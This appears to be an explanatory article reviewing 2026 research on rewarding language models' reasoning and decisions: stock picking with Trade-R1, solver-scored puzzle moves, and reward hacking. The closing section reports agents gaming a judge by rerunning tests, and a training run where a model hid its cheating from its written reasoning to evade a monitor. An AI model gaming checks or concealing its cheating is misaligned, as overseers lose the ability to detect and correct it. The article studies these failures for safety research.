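Picking stocks involves more luck than most tasks, and a careless choice can easily make money. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a daily summary of Chinese financial news and pick stocks from the mainland exchanges. They paired the same news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for troubled companies under new management. The market reward r was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 share index and trading costs.

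Training used GRPO, with eight answers to each prompt. All eight involve the same market, so subtracting the group's average reward removes any luck they share, but not the luck of the particular stocks chosen in each answer.

To judge the reasoning, a program first collects the passages in the news that mention the chosen stocks. A language model then scores three kinds of agreement:

- Factuality: do the passages support the reasoning?
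- Deduction: does the choice follow from the reasoning?
- Consistency: do the passages support the choice?

The reasoning score s is the average of the three. Collecting the passages first cuts the judge's reading from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. It also raised the trained model's test return to 37.8%, from 26.5% when the judge read everything.

Sun and colleagues tried two formulas for the reward. The first adds the score to the market reward:

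reward = r + 2s

The second multiplies the market reward by a factor that depends on whether the trade made money:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r > 0, and r × (2 − s) if r ≤ 0

With perfect reasoning, a gain is multiplied by 1.5 and a loss is unchanged. With the worst reasoning, a gain is halved and a loss is doubled.

The second formula needs two cases because plain multiplication, r × s, penalises bad reasoning less than good reasoning when a trade loses. Suppose a trade loses 5 points. With a reasoning score of 1 the reward is −5, but with a score of 0.2 it is only −1. If all eight answers lose the same amount, the update favours the one with the worst reasoning. A model can't predict with certainty which trades will lose, but if it can distinguish the doubtful ones, it can learn to reason badly about those.

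That seems to have happened. A model trained with plain multiplication had an average reasoning score of 0.711 on winning trades and 0.578 on losing ones. Badly reasoned trades may be more likely to lose, which could explain some of this gap. But even the score on winning trades was well below the untrained model's average of 0.897. With the two-case formula, better reasoning always increases the reward, and the model trained with it averaged 0.966 on losing trades.

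The two-case formula is also flawed, because it rewards a model that reasons well for taking bigger gambles. When the reasoning score is above 0.75, gains count for more than losses. For example, a trade that is equally likely to win or lose 10 points has an expected return of zero, but with perfect reasoning its average reward is 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = +2.5.

Sun and colleagues also argue that the formula reduces noise, because halving the reward for a lucky, badly reasoned gain cuts its variance by 75%. But the formula doubles the losses from equally bad reasoning, which quadruples their variance.

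### What the returns show

Each trained model learned from data from China covering July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered July to October 2025 in both China and the United States, with no further training for the US test. Results for the trained models are averages over five training runs.

| Reward used in training | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
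| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Market return only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
| Reasoning score added | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Two-case formula | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

Training on market returns alone raised the Chinese test return by 5 points, but it halved the reasoning score and increased the share of invented claims from 2% to 23%. A developer who looked only at the returns would have called this a success. Both formulas prevented the decline in reasoning, and the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

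The evidence that better-scored reasoning leads to better trades is much weaker. In China, the model with a reasoning score of 0.437 earned almost exactly as much as the one with 0.974. In the US, no trained model beat the untrained one. The two-case formula did better there than rewarding market returns alone, but its five runs varied so much that the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

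Four months is also a short test, with only about eight separate ten-day holding periods, and the Chinese market rose by 17.9% during that time. Repeating the training five times doesn't solve this, because all five models traded in the same four months and were exposed to the same luck.

The trained models also took more risk. The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's return, usually measured above that of a safe asset, by how much that return fluctuates. Holding the local index gave a higher Sharpe ratio than every trained model in both markets. In China, the largest fall from a peak was 9.8% for the untrained model and 12.0% for the model trained with the two-case formula. The larger fall is consistent with a formula that rewards gambles, but the added score has no such bias, and the model trained with it had an equally large fall.

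The reasoning score measures whether the news, the argument and the choice agree with each other, not whether the trade was a good bet. A model can make a well-supported case for a stock whose price already reflects all the good news. Similarly, an agent can cite a long record of clean migrations as its reason for skipping a backup.

### Checking each action with a solver

If a program can work out the best action, the reward can depend on the decision itself. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three puzzles this way. A solver gives a move +1 if it matches the solver's own choice or is equally good, and −1 if it is illegal. Other legal moves usually get 0.

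Two of the puzzles involve no chance. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the third-party luck of an opponent or a dice roll never enters; the same is true of Sudoku. Minesweeper is different, because the player sometimes has to guess which hidden cell contains a mine. The solver sees only what the player sees. It lists every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and calculates

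P(mine in a cell) = arrangements with a mine in that cell / all arrangements that fit.

If some cells are certainly safe or certainly mined, the best moves are to reveal the safe ones or flag the mined ones. Otherwise the best move is to reveal the cell least likely to hold a mine. If one cell has a 20% risk and another 50%, choosing the first earns +1 even if it explodes, and choosing the second earns 0 even if it is safe. This is very close to rewarding decision quality, though the move with the lowest immediate risk isn't always the best one for winning the whole board.

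| Puzzles solved | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, result only | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Solver scores each move | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The solver loses about a fifth of its Minesweeper boards even though it follows its own rule perfectly. An outcome reward would score those games as failures.

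The model trained on the solver's scores did far better than the others, but probably not mainly because luck was removed, since the gain was also large in Sudoku, which involves no luck. Feedback on every move is much more informative than a single score at the end. The methods also used unequal amounts of computing power, and the comparison tested one trained model per method.

The scores have to be accurate. When Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped the scores of legal moves 20% of the time, the Sokoban success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. The scores also don't reflect how bad a mistake is, since a slightly riskier guess and a reckless one both get 0.

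For the migration, a solver would need the failure rate and a measure of how bad it would be to lose the database. It would then give +1 for every backup and 0 for every skip, so luck wouldn't affect the score. Few agent tasks have such a solver, so Yuan and colleagues also tried replacing it with a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on τ²-bench. The agent earned credit for choosing the same actions as the stronger model. On new airline tasks, it succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% after GRPO. On telecom tasks, which it hadn't trained on, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, little better than the untrained model's 20.2%. An agent trained this way can also pick up the stronger model's bad habits, because if that model skips backups, the agent earns credit for skipping them too.

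### When the agent learns to please the judge

Whatever conduct score is used, an agent in training may find an easier way to raise it than behaving well. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that gives credit for repeatedly fixing and retesting code. An agent can earn that credit by running the same test several times without fixing anything. As a safeguard, the paper proposes simple programs that detect this kind of behavior. They can only subtract points, so the agent can't gain any from them by faking good conduct. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and acknowledge that a longer run might have taught their model to get around its judge.

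The danger is greater when the judge reads the agent's written reasoning, because the agent can change what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

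In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept writing about cheating roughly as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop writing about it. This was one small experiment on a model Google didn't release, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Silence of this kind also makes an agent harder to monitor. *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model reading a coding agent's reasoning was much better at spotting cheating than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Training the agent to write more acceptable reasoning could therefore remove one of the best ways to find out what it is doing.

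Trade-R1 carries this risk because its reward depends directly on the written reasoning. Its score of 0.974 might mean that the model chose stocks by sounder arguments, or that it learned to write convincing arguments for stocks it would have chosen anyway. The solver in *Verifiable Process Rewards* avoids this problem because it evaluates only the moves. A developer can do the same for the migration by having a program check, before it starts, that a backup exists and can be restored. The reasoning then doesn't affect the reward, and a monitor can still read it for signs that the agent plans to skip the backup next time.
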